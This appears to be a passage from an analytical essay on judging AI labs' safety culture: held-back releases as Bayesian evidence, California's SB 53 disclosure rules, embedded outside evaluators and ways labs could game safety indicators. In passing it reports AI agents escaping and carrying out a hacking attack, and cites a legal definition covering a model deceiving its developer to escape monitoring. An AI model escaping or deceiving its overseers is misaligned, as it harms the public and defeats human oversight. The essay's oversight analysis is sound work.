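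Fear of punishment would also bias the answers. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but colleagues who heard about them may be less candid in any survey where their employer could trace their answers.

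### A better indicator than pace

Whether a lab has ever held back a release because of a safety finding says more about its culture than how often it releases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of strong-culture labs have done so but only a tenth of weak-culture labs have. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.10 = 5. For a lab that seemed equally likely to have either kind of culture, Bayes' rule gives

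odds of a strong culture = (1 : 1) × 5 = 5 : 1

probability of a strong culture = 5 / 6 ≈ 83%

In the earlier example, learning that a lab was fast only lowered the probability from 50% to 43%. If a fast lab has also held back a release, and the two facts are independent for labs with the same kind of culture, the combined ratio is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 and the probability is 79%, slightly below the 83% it would be if we didn't know the lab was fast.

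Not having made such a decision is weaker evidence. Half of the strong-culture labs and nine-tenths of the weak ones haven't held anything back, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.56 and lowers the probability that the lab has a strong culture to 36%. A strong-culture lab may have found its problems early enough to fix them without moving the release date, or may not have found a serious problem yet.

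A lab that launches more often also has more chances to hold a launch back. Suppose a careless lab holds back 3% of its launches, perhaps when ignoring the problem would be too embarrassing. With eight launches a year, it has a 22% chance of holding back at least one, while a similar lab with one launch has a 3% chance. Checking only whether each lab held back a launch would make the busier lab look more careful. It would be fairer to count each lab's serious findings before release and the share that changed the release.

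A decision should count as a hold-back only if there is a record of the planned release date, the finding, what staff changed and the result of the retest. Meta's delayed Muse model wouldn't qualify yet.

### Stops made after public harm

A lab deserves less credit for pausing after an incident becomes public, because nearly any lab would then have to do something. Suppose 90% of labs with strong safety cultures and 60% of labs with weak ones would pause then. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and a 50% prior that the lab has a strong culture rises only to 60%.

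Giving such pauses full credit would also reward labs for having incidents, since a lab whose agents had never escaped would have had no reason for a pause like OpenAI's in August 2026. A fair count would list stops that followed public harm separately from stops based on a lab's own findings before anyone outside had complained.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts toward the total for a lab's own findings, but the recent escape may have influenced it. A ratio between 1.5 and 5 seems fair, with a number near the bottom more fitting for readers who think OpenAI would have launched the model in a quieter month.

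Reactive stops are still useful evidence about how a lab learns. Researchers can check whether the lab discovered the harm itself, how long it took to stop, and whether it looked for the same weakness in systems that hadn't failed. These questions apply equally to fast and slow labs.

### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law will produce a lot of information, but outsiders won't see the most useful parts (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

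| What the lab must provide | Who sees it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, with reasons for any material change within 30 days | The public | Whether staff follow it |
| A report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, with risk assessments, results and the extent of outside testing | The public | How long tests lasted and whether they changed the decision |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | A state office, in confidence | Anything outsiders could compare |
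| Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery | A state office, in confidence | Most near misses |
| An anonymous channel for staff who manage serious risks | The company, including its directors | The staff who have other jobs |

From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. But the summary will be anonymized and will combine incidents from all the companies, so readers won't be able to match a lab's incidents to its release pace.

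The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report it.

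Under Illinois's SB 315, outside audits are due to begin in 2028. Auditors could at least check records that a public report leaves out. OpenAI's federal proposal also includes annual audits, but Khan objects that these would test whether a lab had followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. She suggests that labs give a regulator a confidential, unredacted version of the report. She also warns that Congress could override the state laws before a federal replacement works, which would interrupt data collection just as it is getting started.

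The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing culture directly. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under it, developers of the riskiest models are expected to promote a healthy "risk culture". One of its examples of good evidence is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused. However, companies don't have to run such a survey or publish the results.

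California's lawsuit against OpenAI might reveal more than any of these rules, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and its caption doesn't cite SB 53. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", which is the missing-checks explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also blames a culture of rapid development, which is the pressure explanation. But the state could win by showing that the safeguards were inadequate, without proving that haste was the reason.

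California and OpenAI already disagree about access to information. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

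### The embedded evaluators so far

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. By the end of November, Anthropic had done more to keep that promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require some redactions, which METR may question publicly.

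METR published its first assessment under these terms on 5 November. It covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether safety findings change decisions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR listed what it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much of the argument they have to take on trust.

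Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Yet Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has a reason to keep its partner happy.

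OpenAI's pilot with four evaluators, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more limited. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce will have six weeks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz that the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can interview. Those interviews therefore can't replace an anonymous survey, since a lab could leave out its most worried staff.

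Evidence of whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments is most needed here, but Mowshowitz notes that none of the four pilot assessments checks this. Transluce may come closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks that includes information on how test results inform release decisions. If OpenAI lets Transluce publish its findings, outsiders could begin to measure how often test results change releases.

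Evaluators can also do an excellent assessment that nobody acts on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A lab should therefore publish its response to each important finding, including any release it delayed and any recommendation it rejected.

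### How labs could game the indicators

| Indicator | How a lab could look better without being safer | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation window | Count from an early checkpoint, or give testers more weeks but fewer people | The date testers got the launch candidate, and the hours they worked |
| Releases near announced dates | Keep the real deadlines private | Planned dates that the lab files with a regulator in confidence |
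| Share of findings that change a release | Record trivial findings and make easy changes | Outside judgement of which findings were serious |
| Incidents per release | Search less, or divide one launch into several | Who found each incident, and how much people used the model |
| Staff survey | Ask just after bonuses, or leave out contractors | Fixed dates, an outside surveyor and published response rates |
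| Safety staffing | Give existing employees safety titles | What those employees spend their time doing |

A lab can easily lower its number of incidents per release by splitting the same changes into more releases. A lab with four incidents and four releases in a year has one incident per release. If it split the same changes into 20 releases, the rate would fall to 0.2, even though the same four incidents occurred. Researchers should therefore also report incidents per year and per hour of use.

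A lab can make its audits easier to pass by promising less. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a lab breaks its own framework, so a lawyer may advise replacing "we will test for four weeks" with "we will test appropriately". An auditor would then find fewer violations. But the law also requires companies to publish and justify material changes, which gives outsiders a chance to notice the weaker wording. Similarly, Trout cites cases in which insurers encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

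Release pace is the easiest indicator to game. Suppose a lab finishes eight models a year and cuts its public releases from eight to four, while staff keep using all eight. Critics of fast launches would see its pace halve, but the dangers of internal use would be the same. Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed only when third parties can use it, so the four unreleased models would never need a public report. The lab would still have to assess the risks of using them internally and send summaries to the state, but outsiders couldn't read those summaries.

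Regulators can remove this advantage by examining the whole company on fixed dates, whatever it has released. METR tried a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and didn't tie it to public launches. Participation was voluntary, so a lab with something to hide could have refused, and the companies approved which private information METR could disclose. If a law made participation compulsory, a lab would face the same examination whether it sold its newest model or kept it in-house.
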